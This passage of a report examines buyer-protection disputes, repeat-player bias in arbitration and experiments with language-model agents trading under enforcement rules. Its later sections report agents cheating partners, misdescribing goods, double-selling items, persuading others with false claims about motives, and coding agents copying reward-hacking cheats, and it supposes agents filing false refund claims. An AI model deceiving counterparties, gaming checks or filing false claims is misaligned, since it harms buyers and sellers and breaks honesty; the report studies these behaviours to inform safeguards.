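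In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused PayPal of signing customers up for its credit product without their agreement and of mishandling their billing disputes. PayPal agreed to pay $15 million to customers and a $10 million penalty. The case concerned PayPal's lending rather than its purchase protection, and it ended in a settlement, so no court tested the accusations. It is still a useful example of outside correction, because a regulator could demand the records of all the affected customers, while a customer with one mishandled dispute could not have known that others had the same problem.

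Some private dispute rules are meant to limit outside challenges to their outcomes. Under eBay's payment terms, quoted in the British Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN 5008833*, sellers agree not to contest the result of a card dispute that eBay has handled. Consumers in the European Union, Britain and Australia can still complain to an official body or sue under the same terms.

Buyers abuse these systems as well. A customer who received the goods can tell the bank that they never arrived or that someone else used the card. The payments industry calls this friendly fraud. Visa lets shops answer such claims with evidence that the same customer made earlier purchases without disputing them. Visa says that since April 2026 shops can share this evidence with banks through its online tool for order details. eBay can withdraw its guarantee from buyers who abuse it or stop them from asking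 for refunds. It is unclear how common the abuse is, partly because many published estimates come from companies that sell protection against it.

AI agents could make abuse easier. Filing a claim costs the buyer no money, but the trouble of writing messages, finding receipts and waiting holds most people back. An agent could do all of this for every purchase. A principal who told an agent to recover as much money as possible might not know that the agent's claims were false. Only checks based on a buyer's whole history, like the one that exposed the empty boxes, would still work, and they depend on one company seeing all of that buyer's claims. A buyer who spread false claims across several platforms and cards would be harder to catch.

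Defenders of these systems usually argue that a buyer with a $100 complaint has no cheaper remedy. This is a good reason to prefer a quick and imperfect judge to none, but it does not explain why the judge should work in secret. eBay could have a second arbitrator decide a random sample of closed cases without seeing the first ruling, and publish how often the two disagree. At a few cases per hour, a sample of 1,000 would take several hundred hours, which is little work for a system that closes millions of disputes.

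### Where an agent's misunderstanding fits

All three systems decide disputes on whether the goods arrived, whether they matched the seller's description and whether the account holder authorised the payment. A purchase can meet all three conditions even when an agent has misread its principal's instruction, as when an Anthropic employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. PayPal's terms exclude goods that the buyer "didn't want" on receiving them, and eBay's guarantee excludes buyer's remorse. The buyer could not truthfully call the payment unauthorised. New card rules for agents provide better records of an agent's permission to spend, but those records do not put the seller at fault for a misunderstanding.

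The dispute over the $600 customer list comes closer to a valid claim, since the seller's agent called the list "clean". Tsurel and colleagues describe an eBay dispute over a similar word. A buyer went back to the seller of a handbag listed as "LARGE" after shops that stocked the bag told her that its measurements made it a medium. The arbitrator ruled for the seller because the listing also gave the exact measurements, so the buyer could have checked the size herself. If the data seller's agent had stated that up to 8% of entries might repeat, the same reasoning would decide the case in minutes.

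Without such a number, PayPal would have to decide whether the list was "materially different" from its description, which would qualify the buyer for a refund, or merely failed to meet the buyer's expectations, which would not. Proof that the buyer downloaded the file would defeat a claim that it never arrived, but would not help PayPal make this decision. If the seller had compiled the list to order, PayPal would not consider the complaint at all, because its protection against misdescribed goods excludes anything wholly or partly custom-made, such as a logo designed for one customer.

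If the misunderstanding was between the owner and his own agent, neither PayPal nor a bank could recover anything from the agent's supplier through this payment, because the supplier received none of the $600.

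## Statistical studies of bias toward frequent users of private justice

eBay and PayPal do not publish their rulings, so outsiders cannot check whether a seller with thousands of cases wins more often than a seller with one. American arbitration is easier to check. California requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about their consumer and employment cases, including the names of the company and the arbitrator, the dates, and the result. Researchers have used these records to test whether repeat players win more often and, if so, why.

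The idea that frequent users of a legal system have an advantage goes back to Marc Galanter's 1974 essay "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead". Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call it perhaps the most influential article in its field. Galanter explained results in court mainly by the structure of the legal system, and his argument holds even if every judge is impartial. An insurer that fights thousands of claims learns which arguments succeed and rewrites its next policy accordingly. It can also settle a case that might set a bad precedent and wait for a better one. Someone with a single injury claim needs to win it and gains nothing from a better rule afterwards.

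Arbitration gives a firm more ways to use its experience than a court does, because the parties have a say in who decides. Suppose the seller in the $600 dispute over a customer list has sent complaints to arbitration for years under its standard contract. It could have gained an advantage in five ways:

- Choosing the forum: the contract names the arbitration provider, which could lose all of the seller's cases if it displeased the seller.
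- Choosing the arbitrator: the seller knows how the candidates have ruled before, and the buyer probably doesn't.
- Writing the rules: the contract sets deadlines and can stop customers from joining their claims together. For a study of such contracts, Horton (2025) collected 582 arbitration clauses used by the 500 largest American companies.
- Learning: the seller's staff know what evidence persuades arbitrators.
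- Settling bad cases: the seller pays the customers who would probably win and lets the others go to a hearing.

An arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to favour the seller when the seller helps choose the forum or the arbitrator. But a seller that learns from past cases and settles its weak ones would win more often even before a fair arbitrator.

### Win rates against one-time and repeat players

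Lisa Amsler, then publishing as Lisa Bingham, began the statistical work on employment cases. Amsler (1997), in *Employment Arbitration*, examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994 and counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once. Employees won far less often against repeat players, and those who won recovered 11% of what they had claimed, compared with 48% against one-time employers.

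Her sample was small and mixed different kinds of claim. Executives often sue under contracts they negotiated themselves, while lower-paid staff usually rely on a personnel manual that the employer wrote. In a second sample of 203 awards, she found that employees won 69% of cases under negotiated contracts and 21% of cases under manuals. Large employers face more cases under manuals, so they would win more often whoever the arbitrator was.

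*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) avoided this problem by using only cases under procedures that the employer had written. Colvin collected 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) handled from 2003 to 2007, of which 1,213 ended in an award. He counted any award of damages as a win for the employee. The average award, counting losses as zero, was $40,546 against one-time employers and $16,134 against repeat players.

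Consumer cases show a similar gap. The Searle Civil Justice Institute at Northwestern University studied AAA consumer awards from 2007. Its clearest comparison was between firms that had told the AAA where to send claims against them, suggesting that they had faced AAA claims before, and firms that had not. *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015) examined 4,839 consumer cases filed between 2009 and 2013 and sorted companies by how often they appeared. The odds of a consumer win were 79% lower against heavy users than against one-time companies, and 94% lower against the heaviest. *Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) extended the work to 40,775 cases at four providers, including the AAA and its main rival, JAMS.

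| Study | Awards | Claimant wins, one-time firm | Claimant wins, repeat player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler, employment | 270 | 71% | 16% |
| Colvin, employment | 1,213 | 31.6% | 16.9% |
| Searle, consumer | 240 | 56% | 43% |
| Chandrasekher and Horton, AAA consumer | 4,570 | 48% | 25% |
| Chandrasekher and Horton, AAA employment | 1,659 | 24% | 21% |
| Chandrasekher and Horton, JAMS consumer | 289 | 36% | 19% |

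In the Searle row, a "repeat player" is a firm that had registered with the AAA. When the Searle researchers counted appearances as Amsler had, the gap shrank to 55% against 52%, which could be due to chance. The AAA employment row understates the gap because it combines all firms that appeared more than once. After controlling for case type, the employee's lawyer and other factors, Chandrasekher and Horton found that employees were 9.6 percentage points less likely to win against heavy users than against one-time employers, and 14.9 points less likely against the heaviest users. For consumers facing heavy users, the difference was 23.4 points.

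Some of these studies also tested whether arbitrators favour employers who might hire them again. Among Colvin's repeat employers, employees won 18.6% of cases when the arbitrator and the employer met only once, and 12.0% when they met more than once. Employees without a lawyer won only 8% of the cases with more than one meeting. But Chandrasekher and Horton, who counted only second and later meetings, found no clear effect on consumers. They also found that employees were 8.2 percentage points more likely to win when the employer had met the arbitrator before. Experienced lawyers for employees may explain part of this, because they and the employer's lawyers can agree to reuse an arbitrator whom both sides trust. The evidence that repeat players win more often is therefore much stronger than the evidence that arbitrators favour them to get repeat business.

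### How a fair arbitrator can produce unequal results

Two firms each face 100 claims before the same fair arbitrator. Half the claims are strong, with an 80% chance of winning, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. The first firm takes every claim to a hearing and loses 40 of the strong ones and 10 of the weak ones, or 50% in total. The second firm settles 40 strong claims before the hearing. It then loses 8 of the remaining 10 strong claims and 10 of the 50 weak ones, or 30% of the 60 claims heard.

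This is a selection effect. The second firm's customers are not necessarily worse off, because the win rate leaves out the 40 who received settlements. But a biased arbitrator could produce the same win rate. If strong claims won only 50% of the time and weak ones 10%, a firm that settled nothing would also lose 30% of its cases.

The Searle researchers thought selection explained their gap, because registered firms had settled 71% of their cases and unregistered firms 55%. Their figures fit this explanation well. Out of every 100 claims against unregistered firms, about 45 reached a ruling and consumers won about 25. Against registered firms, about 29 reached a ruling and consumers won about 12. If the claims were alike and the arbitrators fair, the registered firms must have settled roughly 16 extra claims, and consumers would have won 13 of them, or about 80%, the same win rate as for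 the strong claims in the example.

Later studies undermine this explanation. Alexander Colvin and Mark Gough studied 10,355 AAA employment cases from 2003 to 2013 and found no evidence that repeat players settled more or less often than other employers. Chandrasekher and Horton found no clear difference in settlement rates for heavy users in AAA consumer cases, and the heaviest users among employers were 10.3 percentage points less likely to settle than one-time employers. At another provider, ADR Services, heavy users settled more often, so selection may matter there.

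Settlement rates are still an imperfect test, because they do not show which claims a firm settled. Suppose a third firm settles 40 of its 100 claims but cannot tell strong claims from weak ones, so it settles 20 of each. It loses 24 of the remaining 30 strong claims and 6 of the remaining 30 weak ones, for a losing rate of 50%. The second firm also settled 40 claims, but its losing rate is 20 points lower. So an experienced firm with an ordinary settlement rate could still be better at choosing which claims to settle.

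Settlements can hide bias as well as make a fair forum look biased. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties settle when they agree about the likely result, so the cases that reach a ruling are mostly close ones. If everybody knows that a forum leans toward firms, claimants accept less in settlement, and the remaining cases may still split about evenly. Consumers won 33% of the AAA cases, compared with 85% to 89% in studies of small-claims courts, but this gap is also hard to interpret because different people bring different claims to each.

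In Consumer Finance Monitor's *New empirical study of AAA arbitrations is a study in contradictions* (2015), two lawyers who defend companies objected to Horton and Chandrasekher's 2015 study because earlier researchers, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had not found the same effect. Horton and Chandrasekher replied that the lawyers had misunderstood the study's purpose. Comparing how different arbitrators treat the same case would help more than collecting further win rates, which could not settle such an argument.

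### Choosing from a random list

Brokerage disputes in the United States allow that comparison. All of them go to one body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so the firm cannot choose the provider. For a small case, FINRA draws ten arbitrators at random and sends both sides the list. Under the rules in force from 2007, each side could strike up to four names and rank the others, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking heard the case. Larger cases used three lists and three arbitrators.

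Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others in the same place and year, after allowing for the allegations, the type of investment and the adviser's record. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation less generous awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

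For 536 cases, the researchers could also see the lists of candidate arbitrators. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those on the same list who gave above-average ones. Early settlement of strong claims cannot explain this gap, because everyone on a list is a candidate for the same case. The researchers also checked whether some arbitrators looked harsh only because they had heard weaker claims. Arbitrators who live far from a hearing are less likely to take the case, whatever its merits, so the researchers used distance to correct for differences in claim strength. The estimates barely changed.

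To see why firms benefit, suppose the ten arbitrators on a list would award 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the same claim, an average of 55%. The firm, which keeps records, strikes the four most generous. The customer does not know who is generous and strikes four at random. The arbitrator is then equally likely to be any of the six least generous, who award 35% on average. If the customer knew as much as the firm and struck the four least generous, only the two who award 50% and 60% would remain, and the average would again be 55%. Real arbitrators differ less than this, but the firm gains in the same way.

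Before 2007, each side could strike as many arbitrators as it liked. When FINRA limited strikes to four, the firms' advantage fell by more than half. This is further evidence against selection of claims as the explanation, since the change affected only the parties' power to choose arbitrators.

Arbitrators can also change how they rule to avoid being struck. FINRA pays them only for the cases they hear, about $1,200 for a typical one. If firms know who is generous and customers don't, every arbitrator has a reason to be slightly less generous than the others on the list. Arbitrators who cared only about money would all end up giving the lowest possible award, so uniform rulings would not be a sign of fairness.

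Comparing arbitrators with one another cannot detect a shift in the whole pool, so Egan and colleagues built a model to estimate it. Customers received 53% of their claims on average. In the model, they would receive 61% if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator, a difference of about $60,000 per case. About 60% of the difference comes from firms' better use of strikes and 40% from arbitrators' efforts to be chosen. The model's figures depend on how much an arbitrator dislikes giving an award he thinks unfair, which the researchers inferred from how awards rose after the 2007 change. The 50% difference in selection does not depend on that inference.

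### When one side picks the provider

In consumer contracts, the firm often chooses the provider as well. The most notorious example is the National Arbitration Forum, an American provider that handled large numbers of debt claims, mostly by credit card companies against their customers. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported in 2007 that the forum's arbitrators in California had ruled for the company in 94% of decided cases. An earlier Ernst & Young study, funded by the American Bankers' Association, found that consumers won 53 of 97 awards, or 55%.

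The two figures are compatible because Ernst & Young looked at claims against lenders, while nearly all of Public Citizen's cases were companies trying to collect debts. Many debtors never answer such a claim, and many do owe the money, so a company would usually win in a fair forum too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found a similar pattern in AAA financial cases from 2010 and 2011. Consumers got some relief in 7 of the 66 cases where they disputed a debt and in 25 of the 92 where they did not.

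Neither win rate could show whether the forum was independent. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the forum, alleging that it had concealed financial ties to the debt collection industry. Within days, the forum agreed to stop taking consumer cases. No court ruled on the allegation, but an investigator could check who had a stake in the forum without estimating how many debtors should have won.

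Researchers have also looked for this bias in disputes over internet domain names. Under rules that took effect in 1999, a trademark owner who thinks someone registered a domain name in bad faith chooses a dispute-resolution provider from an approved list. In 2001 the law professor Michael Geist studied about 3,000 of these cases. Complainants won 82% of the time at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83% at the National Arbitration Forum, which together handled most cases. They won 63% at a smaller provider, eResolution, which closed later that year. Complainants also won 83% of cases before a single decision-maker, whom the provider usually appointed, but 60% before panels of three, which both sides had helped to choose. Geist thought that providers were competing for complainants' business.

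Critics replied that the comparison was unfair because many domain owners never respond. Undefended cases usually go to a single panelist, and the complainant nearly always wins. This could account for most of the gap. If 60% of the single-panelist cases were undefended and complainants won 95% of those, they would have needed to win only 65% of the defended ones to reach 83% overall. That is close to the 60% they won in cases with three panelists.

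Geist also found that six people had decided more than half of the forum's single-panelist cases, and that complainants won over 90% of those. Undefended cases could explain a high win rate, but not why the forum assigned so many cases to so few people. A provider can favour the side that picks it by assigning cases to decision-makers whose views it knows, without asking any of them to change a ruling.

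### Safeguards and their results

Random appointment would remove the advantage firms gain by striking names, and arbitrators would no longer have to please anyone to get work. It would also make awards less predictable. In the model by Egan and colleagues, the standard deviation of awards is 24% lower under the current system than under random appointment. Most of the extra money awarded under random appointment would go to people with strong claims, with the top tenth of awards beginning at 89% of the claim instead of 73%.

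Reforms that sound helpful to consumers can hurt them when only firms are informed about arbitrators. More strikes would let firms remove more of the generous arbitrators. Egan and colleagues estimate that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to gain from being chosen. A wage that did not depend on the number of cases would reduce their incentive to favor firms.

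Researchers have benefited more than claimants from published arbitration records. FINRA's lists include the case numbers for each arbitrator's earlier awards, so a customer could look them up and work out which arbitrators tend to be generous. Egan and colleagues doubt that many people do, since customers often fail to shop around even for simpler things. California's records omit the legal basis of each claim and the arbitrator's reasons. Some companies also use contract terms that forbid people to talk about their arbitrations. Resnik, Garlock and Wang (2020) found that some judges refuse to enforce these terms but many decisions allow them.

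Making the company pay the fees has removed one barrier for claimants. In Colvin's data, the employer paid all the arbitration fees beyond a small filing fee in 97% of cases that ended in an award. The median consumer at the AAA paid none of the arbitrator's fee. But Colvin notes that an arbitrator may be more tempted to please an employer who pays the whole bill. Lower fees also did not bring in many people without lawyers. At the providers in the 2019 study, filings by consumers without lawyers fell from 62 a month to about 55 after a 2011 Supreme Court decision made it easier for companies to ban class actions.

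Lawyers responded to the bans by filing many individual cases at once. One firm filed 1,094 consumer claims against AT&T in a single day, and another filed 1,354 employment claims against Macy's on one day in September 2013. If each AT&T claim had cost $1,059, the median arbitrator's fee for an AAA consumer award, the total would have been almost $1.2 million. Mass filing gives a company a reason to settle even if each claim is small, but it did not obviously help claimants at hearings. AAA consumers whose law firms had handled several cases won 28% of the time, about the same as those without a lawyer. Claims filed together may share the same weakness and so fail together.

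Chandrasekher and Horton propose paying lawyers a bonus for winning in arbitration, so that more of them specialise in it. No state had tried this when they wrote.

### AI providers as repeat players

Large sellers and platforms will be repeat players in disputes over agent purchases, and some platforms will also judge those disputes. But a company that supplies shopping agents to millions of buyers will also be involved in many disputes. According to Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, Galanter's essay asks whether one-time players could achieve reform through coordinated action. A shared AI provider could coordinate buyers in this way, just as it could act as a guild for sellers on a platform.

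The provider might help most by supplying information. Someone with one claim is unlikely to read the past awards of ten arbitrators, but an agent could do it in seconds. In the data from Egan and colleagues, customers whose lawyers specialised in securities arbitration drew arbitrators whose awards were about 8 percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators in cases where customers had no lawyer. Client selection is less of a problem here than in studies of win rates, because the comparison is between the arbitrators who heard the cases rather than the results of those cases.

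The number of informed customers also matters. A single informed customer can strike names as well as the firm does, but she still faces a pool of arbitrators who have learned to please firms. In the model, the pool stops favoring firms only if customers generally are informed, and the average award then rises to about 60%. A provider with millions of users could inform enough customers to have this effect, which no specialist law firm could do alone.

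Unions already handle their members' complaints against employers, much as an AI provider would handle its users' complaints. Both unions and employers are repeat players, and studies of labor arbitration found that different arbitrators ruled in much the same way. But union members can vote out their leaders, while an AI provider's users can only leave, and they may never learn that it handled their complaint badly.

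The provider also has interests of its own, since its agent may be at fault. In the $600 dispute, the owner's agent accepted the word "clean" without asking what it meant. If the provider supplied that agent, it has a reason to blame the seller and not to mention that its agent should have asked. If it also supplied the seller's agent, it has a reason to call the dispute an honest misunderstanding. If it charged fees on completed purchases, as Meta plans to, it would have another reason to go easy on sellers.

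Even a provider with no ties to sellers may accept a settlement that is worse for its users because it saves the provider money. Suppose 100 of its users have $600 complaints against one platform, half strong and half weak as in the earlier example. A fair arbitrator would award them $30,000 in total. The platform offers $270 each, or $27,000, so the users would lose $3,000 as a group by settling. A buyer with a strong claim, who could expect $480 from a hearing, would lose $210, while a buyer with a weak claim would gain $150. If each hearing would cost the provider $40 in staff and computing, it would save $4,000 by accepting. American judges must approve class action settlements partly because lawyers face the same temptation, but nobody reviews a deal between an AI provider and a platform.

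Small sellers could end up at the disadvantage consumers face now. In the example with ten arbitrators, an informed buyer's agent would strike the four least generous, while a craftsman facing his first complaint would strike four at random. The average award would then be 75% of the claim, as far above the fair figure of 55% as the uninformed customer's was below it. An AI provider could therefore offset a large platform's advantage while gaining an unfair one over smaller parties.

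Buyers would be better protected if they could reject a group settlement and take their complaint, with its records, to another company's agent. They would also need a way to find out whether their provider was giving up good claims. Its win rate would not show this, because the provider could raise the rate by dropping difficult complaints. As with eBay's closed cases, an independent adjudicator could check a random sample of the complaints that the provider had dropped or settled.

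## Experiments with AI agents that trade under different enforcement rules

The economic models left open whether AI agents would stay honest when cheating is profitable. Researchers have begun to test this by letting language models trade with each other in artificial markets under different enforcement rules.

### Simple games with one rule added

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four simple games against each other and told each model to earn as many points as it could for itself. Players who care only about their own points end up cheating in these games, even though they would all earn more if everyone cooperated. On a scale where 0 means everyone cheats and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most games, but the newer models almost always cheated.

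The researchers then added one rule at a time. When the same players met repeatedly, the average rose to 0.59. When partners changed every round but could see each other's last three rounds, a simple reputation system, it reached only 0.32. Mediation let a player hand its move to a program with a published plan, such as cooperating if everybody had handed over their moves and cheating otherwise. That brought the average to 0.70. Contracts, under which the software moved points between players depending on what each had done, brought it to 0.80.

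Reputation did badly even though honesty would have earned players more points if they had punished cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, a player gained one point by cheating an honest partner and lost one point in every later round if others stopped cooperating. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so the expected loss was four points. But the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record.

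Showing the models a longer history, which included how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered the average to 0.23. In theory this history should have helped, because a player can then tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues remark that a reputation system requires all the other players to judge each dispute correctly. A platform could instead have one adjudicator read the history and publish the result, much as the judge in the model by Milgrom and colleagues publishes unpaid awards.

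### A market with eight sets of rules

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a more realistic market with three goods and 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make only one of the goods. It lost one point for each unit it made and gained three points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore gained a net four points. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Ng and Shen told every agent in its instructions that it had no obligation to cooperate.

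Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. After round 50 they added four agents that always cheated, then four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, so these made up 16 of the 34 agents by the end. The table gives the average points an honest agent earned.

| Rule | How it worked | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Software carries out the exchange if both sides ask | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
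| Choice of partners | Agents see scores and can cut links to cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | Software warns, fines and then suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| No rules | Agents can only send messages | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party that breaks one pays the victim 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
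| Complaints court | Victims pay to file, and cheats pay a penalty | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Under the rule Ng and Shen call mediation, agents can delegate a trade to software. If both sides do, the software swaps the goods on the agreed terms, so neither side can take without giving. The agents voted at the start on what should happen if only one side delegated, such as cancelling the trade. Mediation in this sense involves no judging or persuasion and is closer to escrow than to a court. It was the only rule under which honest agents' earnings rose each time more cheats arrived. The agents used it for 57.8% of trades, and Ng and Shen recorded no cheating in the rest.

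Each agent's reputation score started at the maximum of 1.0 and fell by a tenth of its value each time the agent cheated. A planted cheat that arrived in round 51 therefore had the same score as an agent that had traded honestly for 50 rounds. Agents could also see how many trades each score was based on, but the score itself gave newcomers the unearned trust that Friedman and Resnick warn about. Agents that could also cut off cheats earned 22% more than agents that could only see scores.

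Contracts did best in the simple games but worse than no rules in Ng and Shen's market. In the games, the players voted once on a single contract and then nearly always accepted it. In the market, every trade needed its own proposal, review and signature. Agents rejected 723 of 4,817 contracts, let another 725 expire, and broke about a fifth of those that came due. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under no rules. A safeguard that takes several steps can cost an honest trader more in lost deals than it saves by preventing fraud.

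### Prevention compared with punishment

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it afterwards. Their complaints court shows how punishment can fail even when the judge has good evidence. A victim paid a one-point fee to file and received three points if the court agreed, for a net gain of two. If the court rejected the complaint, the filer lost the fee and was fined two more points. Filing was therefore worthwhile for anyone with more than a 60% chance of winning. Because the court checked complaints against a public record of trades, a genuine victim should have been almost certain to win. Yet Ng and Shen report that the court rarely prosecuted cheats, and they blame the fee and the risk of the fine, which would mean that victims passed up a nearly certain gain.

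Ng and Shen's account of paid punishment is less convincing. They say that each agent left the cost of punishing cheats to the others. But if no one punished cheats, the agents should have earned about as much as agents with no rules. Instead they earned 189 points against 318 in the first 50 rounds, before any planted cheats had arrived. Perhaps the agents used the punishments to hurt each other. Results may also vary a lot between runs, and Ng and Shen ran each condition only once.

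Their attacks on the mediation rule give some idea of this variation. They replaced the planted cheats with DeepSeek-V3 agents told to reduce everyone else's earnings, and improved these instructions over six versions. The first version raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. The last and strongest lowered them by 13.3%, to 1,350 points, which is still more than honest agents earned under most of the other rules against simpler cheats. The 13.3% loss is a rough figure, because the first version produced a slightly larger gain by accident. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between mediation (1,556 points) and the complaints court (852 points).

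The strongest attack relied on persuasion. The attackers sent 1,099 private messages that cited real trades and added a claim about motives, for example that a partner was giving its best prices to another agent. Honest agents could check the trades but not the claims about motives. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%. Software that guarantees an exchange can't help when agents have been persuaded not to trade with each other.

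Prevention also covers fewer kinds of dispute than punishment does. Every unit of a good in this market was identical, so any exchange on the agreed terms was fair by definition. Customer lists vary in quality, so the same software would not have prevented the $600 dispute.

### A guarantee that the buyer can challenge

A stake combines the two approaches, because an agent that cheats has already deposited the money for its penalty. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a stake in a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, over ten rounds. Sellers could make a good item for $4 or a poor one for $2, and could advertise either as good. The platform fixed the price at $8 for items advertised as good and $3 for the rest. A good item was worth $12 to a buyer and a poor one $4. Buyers learned an item's true quality after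 paying, then rated the seller.

A seller who passed off a poor item as good made $6, compared with $4 for honestly selling a good one. The buyer paid $8 for an item worth $4, losing $4. In a second version of the market, sellers could add a guarantee backed by an $8 stake. A buyer could challenge the guarantee for $1 and received the stake if the item was not as advertised. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss and the buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain. Cheating on a guaranteed item was less profitable on average than selling honestly if buyers challenged more than a quarter of such sales.

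Over five runs of each version, deceptive sales averaged 45.8 per run (about 13% of sales) with ratings alone and 14.0 (3%) with the guarantee. With the guarantee, sellers' profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625 and buyers' gains from $776 to $1,485. Lei and colleagues also planted messages about financial pressures among the sellers. Under the guarantee, deception almost vanished when the messages were about platform fees or debts, but when they were about a price war, it was nearly as common as without the guarantee (8.0 deceptive sales against 9.8).

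The ratings in this experiment had little chance of working. Buyers had a combined $600 to spend each round and bought every item that sellers listed, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. The experiment therefore compares the guarantee with a reputation system that could not punish anyone. Lei and colleagues calculate that a purely selfish seller would have cheated every time without the guarantee, but the agents were far more honest.

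The software also decided every challenge correctly, because it had access to each item's true quality. Suppose that an adjudicator, human or AI, instead wrongly upheld 20% of the challenges against honest sellers. A buyer could then spend $1 to collect $1.60 on average, so it would profit from challenging every purchase. Each honest sale of a good item would cost the seller an average of $1.60 of its $4 profit. With these payoffs, false challenges become profitable once the adjudicator wrongly upholds more than one in eight.

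A stake ties up honest sellers' money too. Each seller had $18 to spend per round, enough to make four good items. If that budget also had to cover the stakes, a seller could offer only one guaranteed good item, at a total cost of $12.

### Services that buyers cannot check

Some buyers can't tell, even after the work is done, whether they got what they needed. A driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such markets with GPT-5.1. Four sellers competed for four buyers, each of whom had either a big or a small problem that only the sellers could diagnose. An expensive treatment cured both kinds, and a cheap one cured only the small kind.

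When the agents met only once, most buyers stayed away unless the rules required sellers to solve the buyer's problem. Under that rule every buyer took part, although many sellers still charged the high price for the cheap treatment. When the agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers took part, but sellers told to maximise their own earnings almost always gave the cheap treatment, whatever the problem. Buyers kept returning to these sellers because their prices were low.

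Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had opposite effects depending on the sellers' goals. With the profit-seeking sellers, the four buyers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they could not. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. With sellers that had no stated goal, buyers earned $184 with recognition and $103 without it.

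Erlei and Meub compared these results with a 2011 laboratory experiment in which people played the same game. The percentages show how often sellers gave the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem. The agents in the table had no stated goal.

| Market | People | GPT-5.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, sellers not recognisable | 73% | 99.8% |
| No rules, sellers recognisable | 64% | 87% |
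| Buyers see which treatment they got, sellers not recognisable | 53% | 100% |
| Buyers see which treatment they got, sellers recognisable | 36% | 99% |

Among people, keeping a record of past dealings and letting buyers see the treatment each reduced cheating, and together they halved it. Among the agents, letting buyers see the treatment did not reduce cheating. A sentence instructing the sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer had a much larger effect, cutting the share of cheating to below 5% in all four markets. But a buyer cannot read the seller's instructions, so this helps only if the seller's principal wants a fair agent.

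The obligation to solve the problem worked because the simulation enforced it perfectly. In a real dispute, someone would have to find out whether the service had failed and why. That difficulty led eBay to exclude services from its guarantee.

### Bad deals that look complete

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and items taken from real eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, they copied the market and had one of five models take over 20 of the agents for another week. Some of these agents kept their ordinary instructions, which told them to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. Others also got sales targets and deadlines, or orders to exploit the other traders.

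Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Deadlines raised the number of attempts from 71 to 107. The seller's principal may not have wanted to cheat anyone, but at least one buyer will not get the item. A platform can prevent most of these disputes by marking an item as sold when its seller accepts an offer. The simulated platform did not do this, because sellers on some real marketplaces manage their own stock and arrange deals by message.

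The orders to exploit others affected the models very unevenly. Across the five models, the share of sellers' deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or worse than described rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 14% to 55.5%, but for the newer GPT-5.5 only from 13% to 16%. The platform's completion rate for all deals fell only from 86% under ordinary instructions to 83%, so an operator who watched only that rate would hardly have noticed the rise in bad deals.

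Exploiting others raised a seller's earnings from $20 to $33 a week. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results on the assumption that any buyer who inspected a bad item would refuse it. Under that assumption, ordinary sellers earned $17.65 and exploitative ones $18.18, so inspection would have removed nearly all the profit from cheating without any fine or ban. The assumption is generous, since real inspections miss things. Buyers also could not inspect items sent by post, which accounted for all 14 of the exploitative sellers' bad deals that remained after the recalculation.

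Escrow has a related weakness when the buyer's confirmation releases the money. In the 30-day market run entirely by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Wang and colleagues counted 321 cases in which a deal went through after an agent confirmed it too early, for example before the delivery date. An escrow service for agents would do better to wait for a delivery record or a fixed inspection period than to rely on the buyer's agent alone.

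Catching one cheat may not stop others from copying the method. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 59 of 172 coding agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though a reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat in nearly every case. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy even cheats that the system had accepted.

### Losses that nobody reports

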